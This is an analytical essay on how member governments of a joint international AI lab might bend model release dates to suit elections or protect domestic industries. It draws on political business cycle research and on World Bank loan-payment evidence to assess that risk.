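# National and electoral capture of deployment timing in a joint international AI lab

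## What it means for a government to capture a deployment date

A joint AI lab is a project to build advanced AI that several governments fund and oversee together. The idea is often called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states funded together because accelerators had become too expensive for each to fund alone. The same cost argument applies to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how states could share the cost of a very large computing cluster and might use it to train frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. It also argues that an international project faces fewer doubts about its legitimacy, especially if its members answer to voters.

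After a joint lab trains a model, someone must decide when to release it. A member government (one with a vote or other formal say in the lab) may care about that date for reasons unrelated to the model's safety, such as an upcoming election or a domestic industry that the model would undercut. A government captures the date when such a private interest shifts the lab's decision away from what the evidence and the members' shared purpose support.

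### Who would hold the decision

No joint lab is in operation, but current plans leave deployment authority (the power to decide whether, when and to whom a system is released) with governments. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single treaty-based facility with a world monopoly on advanced AI. Its first products would be scientific tools, released only after a check that they pose no safety risk. Member states might later deploy its general-purpose systems themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. He thinks the partners are unlikely to vote. The United States would notify and consult them and then decide, and a partner that disliked the result could complain or leave.

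The most explicit plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions, including "when to deploy a model". Companies may buy shares in the project, but only governments vote. The author calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

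Belfield and Forethought both want democracies in charge, with good reason. Elected governments are easier to trust with such a powerful technology, and each will insist on checks against the others. But the accountability that makes a joint lab legitimate depends on elections, so each member government has its own election schedule, which could influence when it wants the lab to deploy.

The nearest thing to a real joint lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), puts the first phase at more than €1 billion and reports private pledges of €800 million over five years. It also mentions plans for 100 million processor-hours of public computing a year, enough to run about 11,400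 processors continuously. Belfield estimates a cluster of roughly that size (10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) for the generation of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, so on public computing alone EFAI would start well behind the frontier. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* nevertheless describes its purpose as work on frontier models, starting in the second quarter of 2027.

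It is unclear who will control EFAI's release dates. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will be the lab's shareholder, while the lab itself hires researchers and chooses projects. The founders have not yet decided which licences it will publish its models under. Interest in shared control extends beyond the seven states launching EFAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body.

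### One system, several dates

Deployment means putting a trained AI system into use, and a lab can do it in stages. The lab's own researchers usually get a new model first, and can use it to write code or help build its successor. Selected users may follow, then anyone who signs up. A military may get the system before or instead of the public. Forethought lists the release of a model's weights as a separate decision. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has them can run it. A lab cannot recall weights once it has published them, whereas it can switch off a service it runs on its own machines.

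Each step has its own date, which may differ between members. Belfield describes two ways of giving members access. In one, users everywhere reach the model through a central service. In the other, the lab sends the weights under tight security to a licensed company or agency in each country, which adapts the model and offers it there, so every member has its own launch to schedule. Belfield's preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies. Partners are grouped into tiers based partly on what they paid, and the tier affects how early they get the aircraft.

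A government's interest in timing depends on the stage of deployment. A public launch can win votes, but few voters would notice whether the lab's researchers began using a model in March or June. That internal use may matter more than the launch. Forethought's draft treaty would let members train very large models outside the project only under checks that those models cannot meaningfully automate AI research, which suggests how much could happen inside the lab before a public release. A government seeking a military advantage wants early access for its armed forces and may be glad if everyone else waits. A government protecting a domestic industry has little objection to internal use but good reason to delay general release. The same member could therefore try to speed up one stage and block another.

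### Hurrying a release

A joint lab is supposed to make deployment less hasty. Belfield argues that a national project has an incentive to deploy quickly for national advantage, whereas an allied project with a clear lead over its rivals could take its time. CFG, a European think tank, makes a similar case for a public-private non-profit lab, which it expects to escape the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". Both arguments concern rivals outside the lab and do little to address the problem of a minister who wants the launch before an election.

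In this example, which uses invented numbers, a lab could release a model three months before its testers would like. The early release would give the members 2 units of extra benefit in total, but add a 1% chance of 1,000 units of harm. One member, which has a 10% share of both the benefit and the harm, has an election coming. A successful launch would raise the governing party's chance of re-election by 3 percentage points. The party values office at 50 units, so this electoral gain is worth 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 units to it.

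| | Extra benefit | Expected harm | Value of better election odds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members together | +2.0 | −10.0 | not counted | −8.0 |
| The member, no election near | +0.2 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| The member, election near | +0.2 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +0.7 |

The lab should wait. The member agrees when there is no election, because it has the same share in the gain as in the danger, but it pushes for release when there is one. The 1.5 units of electoral benefit do not count toward the lab's total, because one party's victory is another's defeat and no treaty would name winning an election as a purpose of the project.

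The result holds even if the government is sincere and the electoral gain is small. Raising the odds of re-election by 1.6 percentage points would offset the member's loss of 0.8. The member may also want an early release while believing that the model carries some risk. If p is the added chance of the harm, the members together gain 2 − 1,000p and should accept an early release only when p is below 0.2%. The member with the election gains 1.7 − 100p and wants the release whenever p is below 1.7%. When p is between those two figures, the member wants the early release and the lab does not. Probably no safety test available today could distinguish a risk of 0.2% from one of 1.7%, so a government could argue in good faith for the early date on evidence that its partners interpret as a reason to wait.

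Whether a member gains from the early release also depends on the size of its share. For a member with a share s of both benefit and harm, the early release is worth 1.5 − 8s units, which is negative once s exceeds 18.75%. Small members are more tempted to release early because they bear little of the harm. The United States, which would hold 52% of the equity in Forethought's plan, would lose 2.66 units from the early release, so it would wait.

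Equity shares determine who receives the profits, but not who suffers a catastrophe, which could fall on the whole world. A member that receives 52% of the benefit and bears 5% of the harm gains 1.04 − 0.50 = 0.54 units from the early release even with no election approaching, so national income alone is a sufficient motive. The interests of domestic companies can add to that motive. Belfield points out that technology firms make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, a leading index of American shares, and that no US government would want to crash the market by shutting them out of the profits from AI. A military advantage would also benefit mostly one member while exposing everyone to the risk.

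### Holding a release back

A member can also gain at the others' expense by blocking a release, even when no catastrophe is involved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release would bring 20 units of total benefit and the testers have no objections. A member with a 5% share would gain 1 unit. But the model would also take customers from an industry that this member protects, such as a national software company with a rival product, and the industry would lose 3 units. The release would leave the member 2 units worse off, so it blocks the release if it has the power. Even after subtracting the industry's loss, the members together give up 17 units.

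In principle, the others could pay the member to consent. Together they stand to gain 19 units, and any payment above 2 units would leave the member better off. But a member that expects payment has a strong incentive to exaggerate the damage, and to claim damage from the next release too.

Elections also give governments reasons for delay. Even if a government favours the release and no company at home stands to lose, it may fear a public quarrel over jobs in the last weeks of a campaign. It only needs to postpone the release until after the vote, and outsiders will find such a delay hard to distinguish from caution.

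A government captures a deployment date only when its preference for an earlier or later launch changes the lab's decision. If it presses for an early launch and loses the vote, it has not captured the date. The voting rules affect how easily one member can turn its preference into the lab's decision.

### Telling capture from political judgement

Governments are in the lab to exercise judgement, and they will disagree for respectable reasons. One may accept more risk for the sake of medical research, while another may put more weight on employment. If every such disagreement counted as capture, the term would apply to any decision that someone disliked.

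A workable test for capture is to hold the evidence on the model and the members' values fixed, and ask whether a change in election calendars or in the location of the industries that stand to lose would change the deployment date. For example, there is capture if the date would have been different had the election fallen a year later or had the affected industry been in another country. A government that always refuses releases with an added risk above 0.1%, regardless of the point in the parliamentary term or whose industry is at stake, passes the test even if its refusals frustrate its partners.

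Both invented governments fail the test. Without the election, the first goes from +0.7 to −0.8 and prefers to wait. Without the industry, the second goes from −2 to +1 and votes for release. The test works in the second case only if the imagined move takes the industry out of the membership altogether. If the industry moved to another member with a similar share, that member would block release instead, the date would not change, and the test would miss the capture.

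Capture begins when a member has agreed to decide for a shared purpose and decides for a different one. One could object that national governments exist to look after their own citizens, so the location test condemns ordinary representation. This objection is partly right, because a treaty could openly grant members the right to protect a named national interest, and a member that used this right would be keeping to the treaty.

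The election calendar is a harder problem because it can change the risk itself. A model that writes persuasive falsehoods is more dangerous three weeks before a vote than three weeks after. Delaying deployment for that reason is a response to evidence, so E and C are no longer separate. Unequal treatment can still reveal capture, since a lab that worries about election interference should wait for the elections of small members as readily as for those of large ones. An outgoing government may also delay deployment because it thinks its successor should make a lasting choice. The date then moves with the calendar although nobody gains by it, so the test would indicate capture even though most people would consider the delay restraint.

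A member may also try to influence the evidence. If it cannot change the vote, it might get the testers to finish early or ask them for one more study. If E is held fixed after such interference, the decision appears free of capture, so the test has to cover the schedule of the safety work as well as the final vote.

### Why one decision proves little

The test is hard to apply to a single decision because nobody can rerun a release with the election on a different date. The government will nearly always have a public reason that fits the facts, since the evidence on risk is consistent with more than one release date. Sometimes an official admits in minutes or a diary to having waited for the vote, which settles the question, but such records tend to appear decades later, if at all.

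Releases also fall shortly before elections by coincidence more often than one might expect. If a country votes every four years, the six months before each election, when a government's timing incentives are strongest, make up an eighth of the calendar, so one release in eight would fall in that window by chance. The odds are much higher for a joint lab because any member's election could look suspicious. Forethought proposes nine founding members. If each votes every four years and the dates are unrelated, at least one is within six months of its next election about 70% of the time. An observer who looks for a responsible government only after the release will therefore usually find one with an election approaching, even if no government influenced the date.

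Many release decisions taken together are more informative than one. Out of 40 releases, chance would put about 5 in the pre-election window of a member named in advance. If the releases were independent of one another, the odds against chance putting 12 or more there would be more than 300 to 1. The decisions can't be rerun under different conditions, but researchers can partly make up for this by comparing releases with similar test results inside and outside the window, or members with and without an exposed industry. These comparisons work best where the law fixes election dates. A prime minister who can call an early election may do so because the lab has just delivered good news, in which case the launch affected the election date. Even a clear pattern would not show which of the 12 releases a government had hurried.

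A joint lab would need decades to build up such a record. Belfield expects a decision to move on to the next cluster and frontier training run every one to two years, and at that pace 40 general releases would take 40 to 80 years. Counting internal use, military use and each member's own launch separately would give more dates, but they would be correlated and so carry less information than the same number of independent dates. For the foreseeable future, statistical evidence about governments and shared dates has to come from bodies that make decisions far more often than any AI lab will.

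## What research on election timing shows

Economists have spent half a century studying whether governments time their economic decisions to suit elections. A political business cycle is a pattern in which governments time economic policy to look good before a vote. A political budget cycle is the same pattern in public spending, taxes and deficits. For the survey *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, Dubois (2016) read 530 articles and books, on subjects as far apart as electricity supply and international lending. An AI release differs from a budget in important ways, so the reasons for the cycle matter here as much as its size.

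### Stimulating the economy before a vote

The economist William Nordhaus published the first formal model of the political business cycle in 1975. In his model, voters dislike unemployment and inflation, judge the government on its record, and remember recent months better than distant ones. The government can lower unemployment quickly by spending more or making borrowing cheaper. Inflation builds up more slowly, because people raise their expectations only after they see prices rise. A government that wants re-election therefore stimulates the economy before the vote and brings inflation down afterwards, which raises unemployment early in the new term. By the next election, voters have forgotten much of that unemployment, so the government can repeat the cycle.

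Findley (2015), in *Hyperbolic Memory Discounting and the Political Business Cycle*, writes the government's aim as maximising

V = ∫₀ᴱ f(u, π) · M(E − t) dt

E is the election date, and u and π are unemployment and inflation at time t. f is the effect of the economy at that moment on the vote, and f falls when either rate rises. M is the share of that moment that voters still remember on election day. It equals 1 for election day itself and gets smaller the earlier the date.

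The government cannot choose both rates freely, because inflation tends to rise when unemployment falls. Nordhaus (1989), in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, restated the problem for a term of office with two halves, which makes it easier to solve. Inflation in the second half is

π₂ = π₁ − a(u₂ − u*)

so it stays where it was if unemployment equals the "natural" rate u*, and rises if the government pushes unemployment lower. The same rule links the first half to the term before. The government's loss of votes grows with

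(u₂ − û)² + bπ₂² + [(u₁ − û)² + bπ₁²] / (1 + μ)

where û is the unemployment rate voters would like best, π now stands for inflation above their preferred rate, and b is the weight they put on it. The number μ measures forgetting. If μ is 0, voters remember both halves equally well; if it is 1, the first half counts for half as much. The government loses fewest votes when

u₂ − û = abπ₂ and u₁ − û = ab[π₁ + (1 + μ)π₂].

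Unemployment in the first half of the term lowers inflation in both halves, so the government gets credit for lower inflation twice before the vote. Unemployment in the second half also lowers inflation for years, but most of that benefit arrives after the election, too late to win votes. The government therefore accepts higher unemployment early in the term.

In one of his simulations, Nordhaus set a at 0.8, b at 0.4, the natural rate at 6% and the voters' preferred rate at 4%. If voters remember the whole term perfectly, unemployment settles into a cycle of 6.6% in the first half of each term and 5.4% in the second. If they give the first half only half as much weight, the cycle widens to 6.9% and 5.1%. Average unemployment is 6% in both cases, so the manipulation creates no lasting jobs, and it leaves voters with more inflation than they want. The cycle appears even when voters forget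 nothing, provided that they ignore what will happen after the election.

The size of the swing in unemployment depends on how voters forget past economic conditions. Nordhaus assumed in 1975 that memories of the economy fade by 3% a year, but Findley cites later estimates of between 50% and 144%. At the highest rates Findley considers, Nordhaus's model gives absurd results, with unemployment swinging between 4% and 95%. Psychologists have found that people forget recent events quickly and older ones slowly. When Findley built that pattern into the model, the swing shrank to between 2.7 and 2.9 percentage points, close to the 3.4-point average for American recessions since 1948. This similarity in size is not evidence that elections caused those recessions.

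### Voters who cannot be fooled

A pre-election stimulus would win no votes if voters were what Nordhaus calls "ultrarational", meaning that they know as much as the parties do, look ahead and forget nothing. Such voters would expect the boom to harm the economy later, and a government that knew this would have no reason to create one. Dubois notes that in April 1975, the same month Nordhaus's model appeared, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace published the paper that made this way of thinking dominant.

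More than a decade later Rogoff and Sibert (1988), in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, showed that a cycle can survive among rational voters if the government learns something before they do. In their model every government must provide the same services, G, and

G = ε + τ + Δ

where τ is the tax that citizens pay openly and Δ is money that the government raises later by a more damaging route, through inflation. The remaining term, ε, is competence, meaning the amount that good administration saves. Voters receive their tax bills before the election but learn about Δ only afterwards. Competence lasts for a while, so they want to know how competent the government has recently been.

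As an invented example, suppose that services cost 100 and a government's competence saves 10, so it could honestly charge voters 90. If voters expect a government of that quality to charge 85 and raise the other 5 later, they will correctly infer from a bill of 85 that its competence saves 10. A bill of 90 would make them think the government was less competent than it is. The government therefore charges 85, and although this deceives nobody, the country is still worse off because 5 of the bill was postponed.

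The least competent governments in this model don't distort at all, because voters identify them anyway. Those of middling ability distort most. Low taxes can signal competence only if governments care at least a little about the country's welfare. A government that cared only about winning would accept any amount of damage to improve its chances even slightly, so voters could not judge its competence from a low tax bill.

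Rogoff's 1987 working paper *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, whose final version appeared in 1990, extended the argument to what governments spend money on. Voters see some spending at once, but they see public investment only in the next period, when it comes into use. Before an election, a competent leader cuts taxes and raises visible spending, and cuts investment to pay for both. An incompetent leader has less left over for investment to begin with, so each further cut does more harm, and in Rogoff's main result such leaders do not try to imitate the competent ones.

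Testing an AI model resembles the investment in Rogoff's model. Voters can see a launch during the campaign, but they won't learn that the lab cut its tests short unless something later goes wrong. If the comparison holds, the member government most tempted to skip tests may be the one most confident in the system, because it expects to lose least by skipping them. This is a concern because a government can be confident in a system that is unsafe.

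Rogoff thought that the budget cycle might be worth the harm it does, since it tells voters who is competent, and that attempts to suppress it could push leaders towards more harmful signals. This defence is weaker for a joint lab. The leader in Rogoff's model is also a citizen and shares in the loss of investment, whereas most of the possible harm from a small member's actions would fall on its partners. In the later models that Hanusch and Keefer describe, every incumbent has a reason to manipulate, even though leaders are as uncertain about their own competence as voters are.

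### How large the effect is

Early researchers looked for the cycle in unemployment and inflation and disagreed about whether it existed. Findley cites a review that found roughly equal evidence on each side. The strongest single case is still Richard Nixon's first term, according to *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States*. His administration held the economy back for two years and then stimulated it before the 1972 election, but one presidency is weak evidence for a general pattern.

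Governments do not control unemployment very well. The political scientist Edward Tufte argued in 1978, as Dubois reports, that a government looking for votes needs tools that are "easy to start-up quickly" and bring obvious benefits to many people straight away. Taxes and public payments fit that description. *Macroeconomic Policy and Elections in OECD Democracies*, a study of 18 rich economies by Alesina, Cohen and Roubini, found that coming elections had very little effect on growth or unemployment, but it found some signs of looser budgets and easier money. A release date is more like a budget than like unemployment. Nobody can produce a frontier model on demand for a campaign, but a government with enough influence can move the launch of one the lab has already finished.

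Budget cycles are more common where democracy is recent. In *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies* (2005), Brender and Drazen found that deficits grew around elections in a large group of countries, but the pattern disappeared when they removed the new democracies. They suggest that voters in new democracies have little experience of elections or lack the information to recognise manipulation. Voters in established democracies may even punish it. In *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, Brender and Drazen examined 74 countries between 1960 and 2003 and found no group in which deficits helped leaders win re-election. In developed countries, especially old democracies, election-year deficits reduced the chances of re-election.

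The division between old and new democracies may be less clear-cut. *Political budget cycles and election outcomes* (2013) covers 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005. Elections hardly affected the budget in most of them, but the exceptions included both established and young democracies. In those countries, the extra spending won votes for the governing parties, though not many. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether manipulation wins votes. This difference matters less for a joint lab than it seems to, because a minister who wrongly believes that a launch will win votes will press for it as hard as one who is right.

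Research that combines many earlier estimates is the best guide to the overall size of the effect. *Seeing the forest through the trees* (Philips, 2016) combines 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015. Around elections, spending and debt rose while revenue and the budget balance fell. The changes were small but too consistent to be due to chance.

Even a small average may be too high if researchers or journals prefer positive results. The usual check compares precise studies with imprecise ones. Without such a preference, imprecise studies should miss the true effect in both directions. If most of them miss on the high side, low estimates have probably gone unpublished, and a statistician can estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. In *Political Budget Cycles*, Mandon and Cazals (2019) ask whether the manipulation is by leaders or by researchers,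 and the answer seems to be some of each. In a related chapter that uses 1,037 estimates, Cazals and Mandon conclude that manipulation of national budgets is, on average, limited at best, and that researchers have overestimated it.

A low average can hide large effects in particular elections. A government that is sure to win has little reason to take risks, and several studies in Dubois's survey find stronger cycles where the government is unpopular or the race is close. Manipulation is also more likely when voters are poorly informed or parties have sharply different programmes. Coalitions seem less able to manipulate policy because the partners have to agree, though other researchers dispute this. *Do fiscal rules constrain political budget cycles?* adds that budget transparency may also matter. If a joint lab has only a few frontier releases in a decade, elections could leave most of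 them unaffected and the lab could still make its worst decision in the one year when an influential member faces a close vote.

### From budgets to releases

Nordhaus applied his argument beyond the business cycle to any decision that trades the present against the future, including the treatment of nuclear waste and controls on sulphur emissions, both of which governments had put off. He expected parties to bring benefits forward and postpone burdens wherever voters understand the trade-off poorly. Releasing advanced AI can involve the same kind of trade-off.

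A government can reverse a budget boost and repeat it, for example by raising pensions before one election, tightening the budget afterwards and doing the same four years later. In Nordhaus's model, the damage recurs each term but stays within a limit. A lab cannot take back published weights, undo an accident or erase what competitors have learned. The small effects found in budget research therefore don't imply that a badly timed release would do little damage. If elections move launch dates by only a few weeks on average, the shift could still be disastrous for one model, even if it is harmless for most.

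Voters also get less practice at judging AI releases than at judging budgets. Evidence from new democracies suggests that manipulation works best on people who have not seen it before, and every electorate is new to advanced AI. Brender and Drazen's reassuring results for old democracies come from voters who had lived through many budgets. It is a reasonable guess that voters judging an AI launch would behave more like those in a new democracy. Established democracies do, however, have experienced journalists and opposition parties who would watch for launches timed for political gain.

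At the lowest of the later estimates that Findley cites, memories fade at 50% a year, so good news from three years before an election keeps about 22% of its weight on polling day, while good news from six months before keeps about 78%. Since each new model has only one launch, a government that wanted the publicity would hold a finished model until the campaign was near. But if people would go on using the model every day, an early release would keep winning goodwill until the vote, so the election cycle can hurry the release of a popular technology as well as delay it.

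A government that expects to lose has a different motive, which is to constrain its successor. Economists have modelled leaders who borrow heavily before leaving office so that their successors will have less money to spend, and Dubois reports one study that found evidence of this. Publishing a model's weights would constrain a successor more than debt does. A government that cared about open access to AI might therefore hurry publication even if it had no hope of gaining votes.

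A government with sincere beliefs about AI policy can still time its decisions to suit elections. Nordhaus showed that even a party that wants office only to carry out its programme will move benefits to just before a vote if voters ignore the future, because it must win first.

The models do not all make the same assumptions, but taken together they suggest when an approaching election should speed up a release and when it should slow one down:

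| | Conditions for a rush | Conditions for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Voters notice them before the election | They arrive after the election, or go mainly to people abroad |
| Harms | They appear after the election, or only experts can detect them | They appear at once, as visible job losses do |
| Credit and blame | The government can claim the launch as its own success | Partners or companies get the credit and the government gets the blame |
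| Public opinion | Voters want the technology | Voters fear or dislike it |

A close election strengthens both tendencies. A general-purpose AI system is likely to meet some conditions in each column, for instance by giving millions of people cheap legal advice while putting clerks out of work, so the government's choice depends largely on which voters it needs. Joint ownership should make governments less eager to rush, because voters can learn little about any one government's competence from a launch by nine governments on the same day. If a licensed company in each country launches the model separately, as Belfield suggests might happen, each government can again claim credit for its own launch.

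There is less evidence that governments delay unwelcome decisions until after an election. Most of the budget research tests whether they hand out benefits early, and it measures spending and deficits rather than postponed decisions. A government that moves good news to just before the vote should, by the same logic, move bad news to just after it, but the meta-analyses cannot confirm this for the deployment of a technology.

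Covaxin, an Indian Covid-19 vaccine, is an example of political pressure on a technology's schedule, although the date was not an election. On 2 July 2020 the head of the Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's medical research body, which was developing the vaccine with the company Bharat Biotech, wrote to the hospitals that were to test it. He set 15 August, India's Independence Day, as the latest date for a public launch, after the completion of all clinical trials. No volunteer had yet received a dose. He told the hospitals to start enrolling people by 7 July and warned that the council would take a very serious view of any failure to comply.

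Scientists objected immediately. The Indian Academy of Sciences called the timetable unreasonable, because each stage of a trial needs time for volunteers to develop an immune response and for researchers to check the results before moving on. The council replied that it had only wanted to cut red tape. India's drug regulator approved Covaxin for restricted emergency use on 3 January 2021, nearly five months after the Independence Day target but still before the large final-stage trial had shown how well the vaccine worked.

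In this case, the schedule was tied to a national date rather than an election. India had held a general election in 2019, and the next was not due until 2024. The pressure also fell first on the hospitals and their ethics committees, which were producing the evidence, rather than on the regulator who would make the final decision. In a joint lab, the voting record would not show pressure of this kind.

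## World Bank loans that move faster before elections

The World Bank lends to developing countries and pays out most loans in instalments over several years. Between 1984 and 2010, its investment projects alone received payments in about 200,000 project-months. This gives researchers a long series of dated decisions, which a joint AI lab would lack. The Bank's charter prohibits it from considering politics, yet several studies have found that its money tends to arrive at times that suit the United States, its largest shareholder.

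### Formal votes and informal influence

A board of executive directors, who represent the member governments, approves each loan by simple majority. Members with more shares have more votes. The United States had about 16% of the votes at the time of *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?* (Kersting and Kilby, 2016), too few to veto a project. Congress requires the American director to vote against some loans, such as those for palm oil or steel projects that would compete with American producers, but the board routinely approves loans that the United States opposes.

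The board's role in a project ends when it approves the loan. It doesn't vote on the timing or size of individual payments, so a government that wants to change the timing has to use informal influence, meaning a powerful member's sway over an organisation's staff and decisions outside its formal votes. Dreher, Lang and colleagues describe in *Bilateral or Multilateral?* how this works at the Bank and at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Managers draft proposals to avoid American opposition. American officials also take part in important discussions, which is easier because both institutions have their headquarters in Washington.

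The political scientist Randall Stone has tried to explain why other members tolerate this. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), he argues that a state that can easily act alone cannot credibly promise to follow rules that would badly damage its interests, so weaker members let it have its way when it cares intensely about something. In *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013), he adds that weaker members get more formal power in ordinary times than their strength would justify in return. Using informal influence has drawbacks for the leading state, mostly bad publicity. If these were too small, the leading state would interfere all the time and the others would leave, and if they were too great, the leading state might leave.

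In a talk on the book, summarised in PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*, Stone said that the United States runs the IMF with 17% of the votes. It often steps in before the managing director has made a proposal. Members who disagree usually abstain when the proposal reaches the board, so a record of the votes would show little sign of the dispute.

Stone expects informal influence to be easiest where members leave decisions to an organisation's executives, and hardest where a court-like body has to justify its rulings in legal terms. A joint lab would probably let its executives decide a good deal, including the testing schedule and the order in which users get access. The United States could also build advanced AI without the lab, an outside option that would lead its partners to defer to it.

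### How elections change the speed of payment

Kersting and Kilby (2014), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, collected monthly payment records for 6,381 World Bank projects approved between 1984 and 2010. Investment projects made up 5,367 of these, and the rest were development policy loans, which a government receives in return for economic reforms. They measured how many months the Bank took to pay out a quarter of each loan. The average for investment projects was 36 months.

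The paper measures a government's friendliness towards the United States using only the United Nations General Assembly votes that the US State Department designates as important. A government scored 1 on such a vote if it voted the same way as the United States, 0 if it voted the opposite way, and ½ if one of the two abstained or was absent. Its alignment in any month was its average score over the previous 12 months. Across the investment projects, alignment averaged 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

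Kersting and Kilby looked only at elections that decided who would lead the government. They counted an election as competitive if the country had more than one legal party, allowed opposition and offered voters a choice of candidates. The investment projects overlapped with the run-up to 316 such elections in 89 countries, and the pre-election window was the 12 months before each one.

The table shows the predicted time to pay out a quarter of an investment loan for governments whose alignment is one standard deviation below and above average.

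| | No election approaching | Election approaching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low alignment (0.27) | 39.6 months | 41.9 months | +2.3 |
| High alignment (0.61) | 32.7 months | 30.4 months | −2.3 |

"Election approaching" here means that 29% of the project's months fell in a pre-election window, the average among projects that overlapped with such a window at all. For a typical project, 29% is about ten months, so a friendly government gained a little over two months over those ten.

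The estimated effect of an election, in months, is

s × (20.24 − 45.98A)

where s is the share of the project's months in a pre-election window and A is alignment. The effect is zero when A is 0.44, which happens to be the average. Faster payments to friends and slower payments to others therefore cancel out, and when Kersting and Kilby left this interaction out of the calculation they found no significant election effect. The same thing could happen in a joint lab. If a powerful member hurried releases before its friends' elections and held them back before other members' elections, a simple count of releases in pre-election windows might look normal.

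The pattern was similar in a second analysis, which used the amount paid each month. Payments were significantly larger before elections when alignment was above 0.52 (32% of the observations) and significantly smaller when it was below 0.23 (17%). For governments in between, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for delay. When Kersting and Kilby excluded 808 projects that had not received a quarter of their loan by the end of 2010, their estimates implied that a friendly government still gained about 2.2 months, while an unfriendly one lost only about 0.6. This may understate the delays, since the excluded projects could include those that political pressure stalled the longest. The journal version, *With a little help from my friends* (2016), keeps both conclusions.

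### Other explanations for the pattern

The gap in payment speed between friendly governments and others widens before elections, and neither borrowers' haste nor better administration explains why. A government facing an election has its own reasons to want money quickly and might hurry through the paperwork for loans it already has, but if that were the whole explanation, payments would speed up for friendly and unfriendly governments alike. Friendly governments might also be better administrators, but good administration should speed up payments all the time.

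One version of the borrower explanation is still possible. Friendly governments might press harder than others before an election because they expect the Bank to agree. The friendship would then affect the timing without anyone in Washington having to intervene.

Governments can also move elections, perhaps to coincide with a flow of money, and 80 of the 316 elections took place earlier or later than scheduled. Leaving those 80 out made little difference. Whether the borrower had an IMF programme did not matter either, so the pattern does not seem to be a side effect of American influence at the IMF. Kersting and Kilby also found no effect before uncompetitive elections, as one would expect if the purpose is to help a friendly government win, but 13 such elections were too few for a convincing test.

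The influence may not be purely American. Payments also accelerated before elections for governments that voted with the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies that includes the United States, so several rich shareholders may favour the same governments. The evidence is also entirely statistical. Kersting and Kilby infer pressure from which governments benefit and when, without documents showing that an official asked to move a payment. A similar test at the Inter-American Development Bank, which looked at payments in general rather than before elections, found no convincing sign of consistent American influence.

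### The stages before and after the vote

A government can also gain from announcing a new loan during the campaign. Expected new investment lending was about 15% higher before elections, but the evidence for this was weak, and the increase did not depend on whether the borrower was aligned with the United States. The increase could come from borrowers asking for more money before elections. Aligned countries did receive more new loans in general, so politics affects who gets them. Favouritism linked to elections appeared only in the payments made after loans were approved.

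One reason may be that payments attract less attention, since the board votes on each new loan but plays no part in the instalments. Another possible reason is that new investment loans take a long time to prepare and are slow to pay out. Only 6% of them paid out a quarter of their value within a year of approval, so a government seeking money before an election would do better to speed up a loan it already has. The investment data cannot separate these two reasons.

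Kersting and Kilby found no election effect in development policy loans, although these pay out quickly, reaching a quarter of their value in a median of four months. Voters may dislike the reforms attached to such a loan or take it as a sign that the government has mismanaged the economy. The Bank also pays many of the newer loans in a single instalment soon after the board approves them, which leaves little to adjust. Favouritism before elections thus appeared where staff made many small decisions after board approval, but not where the money followed almost automatically.

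The period before the vote can be flexible too. *The political economy of project preparation* (Graham 2013) summarises a separate study by Kilby, which found that the Bank prepared projects up to 25%, or 126 days, faster for countries that voted with the United States on important matters. Countries with a seat on the UN Security Council or the Bank's board also got faster approval. The directors could follow the voting rules exactly and still receive a proposal on a date that suited one member.

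Everyone can see the public launch of an AI model, so it is more like the approval of a loan than the payment of an instalment. If the World Bank is a guide, a powerful member could more easily change less visible dates, such as when testing starts.

### When the president lacks a majority in Congress

Kersting and Kilby (2016) studied when the United States uses its influence at the Bank. A president who wants to help a foreign government can offer American aid directly, but Congress must fund it. Informal pressure on the Bank does not need Congress's approval, and Congress cannot easily observe it. Kersting and Kilby therefore expected presidents to use more of this pressure under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers.

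To test this, they reanalysed four earlier studies that one or both of them had worked on. In the election study, the estimated effect of alignment on payment speed before an election was about six times as large under divided government and indistinguishable from zero under undivided government.

The pattern was similar in a study of whether the Bank enforces the conditions of its reform loans. High inflation usually suggests that a borrower has not carried out the agreed policies. It was associated with lower payments to countries that had made no concessions to the United States in UN votes, but with almost no difference in payments to countries that had. This leniency was clear under divided government and disappeared otherwise.

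Divided government was more common, so there are fewer data for other years. The study of loan conditions, for example, has 223 observations from those years and 875 from years of divided government. Kersting and Kilby do not claim that American influence vanishes when one party controls everything, or that the difference between the two periods is statistically significant. They rely on the consistency of the four results. That consistency is some evidence, but the results are not independent, because the studies cover the same bank over overlapping years.

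Dreher and colleagues propose a related motive. A president can use an international body for a favour that would be controversial at home, because voters and opposition politicians find it hard to trace the body's decisions to any one government. China could have vetoed the Security Council resolution that authorised force against Iraq in November 1990, but did not. According to the congressman Henry Gonzalez, the American administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards.

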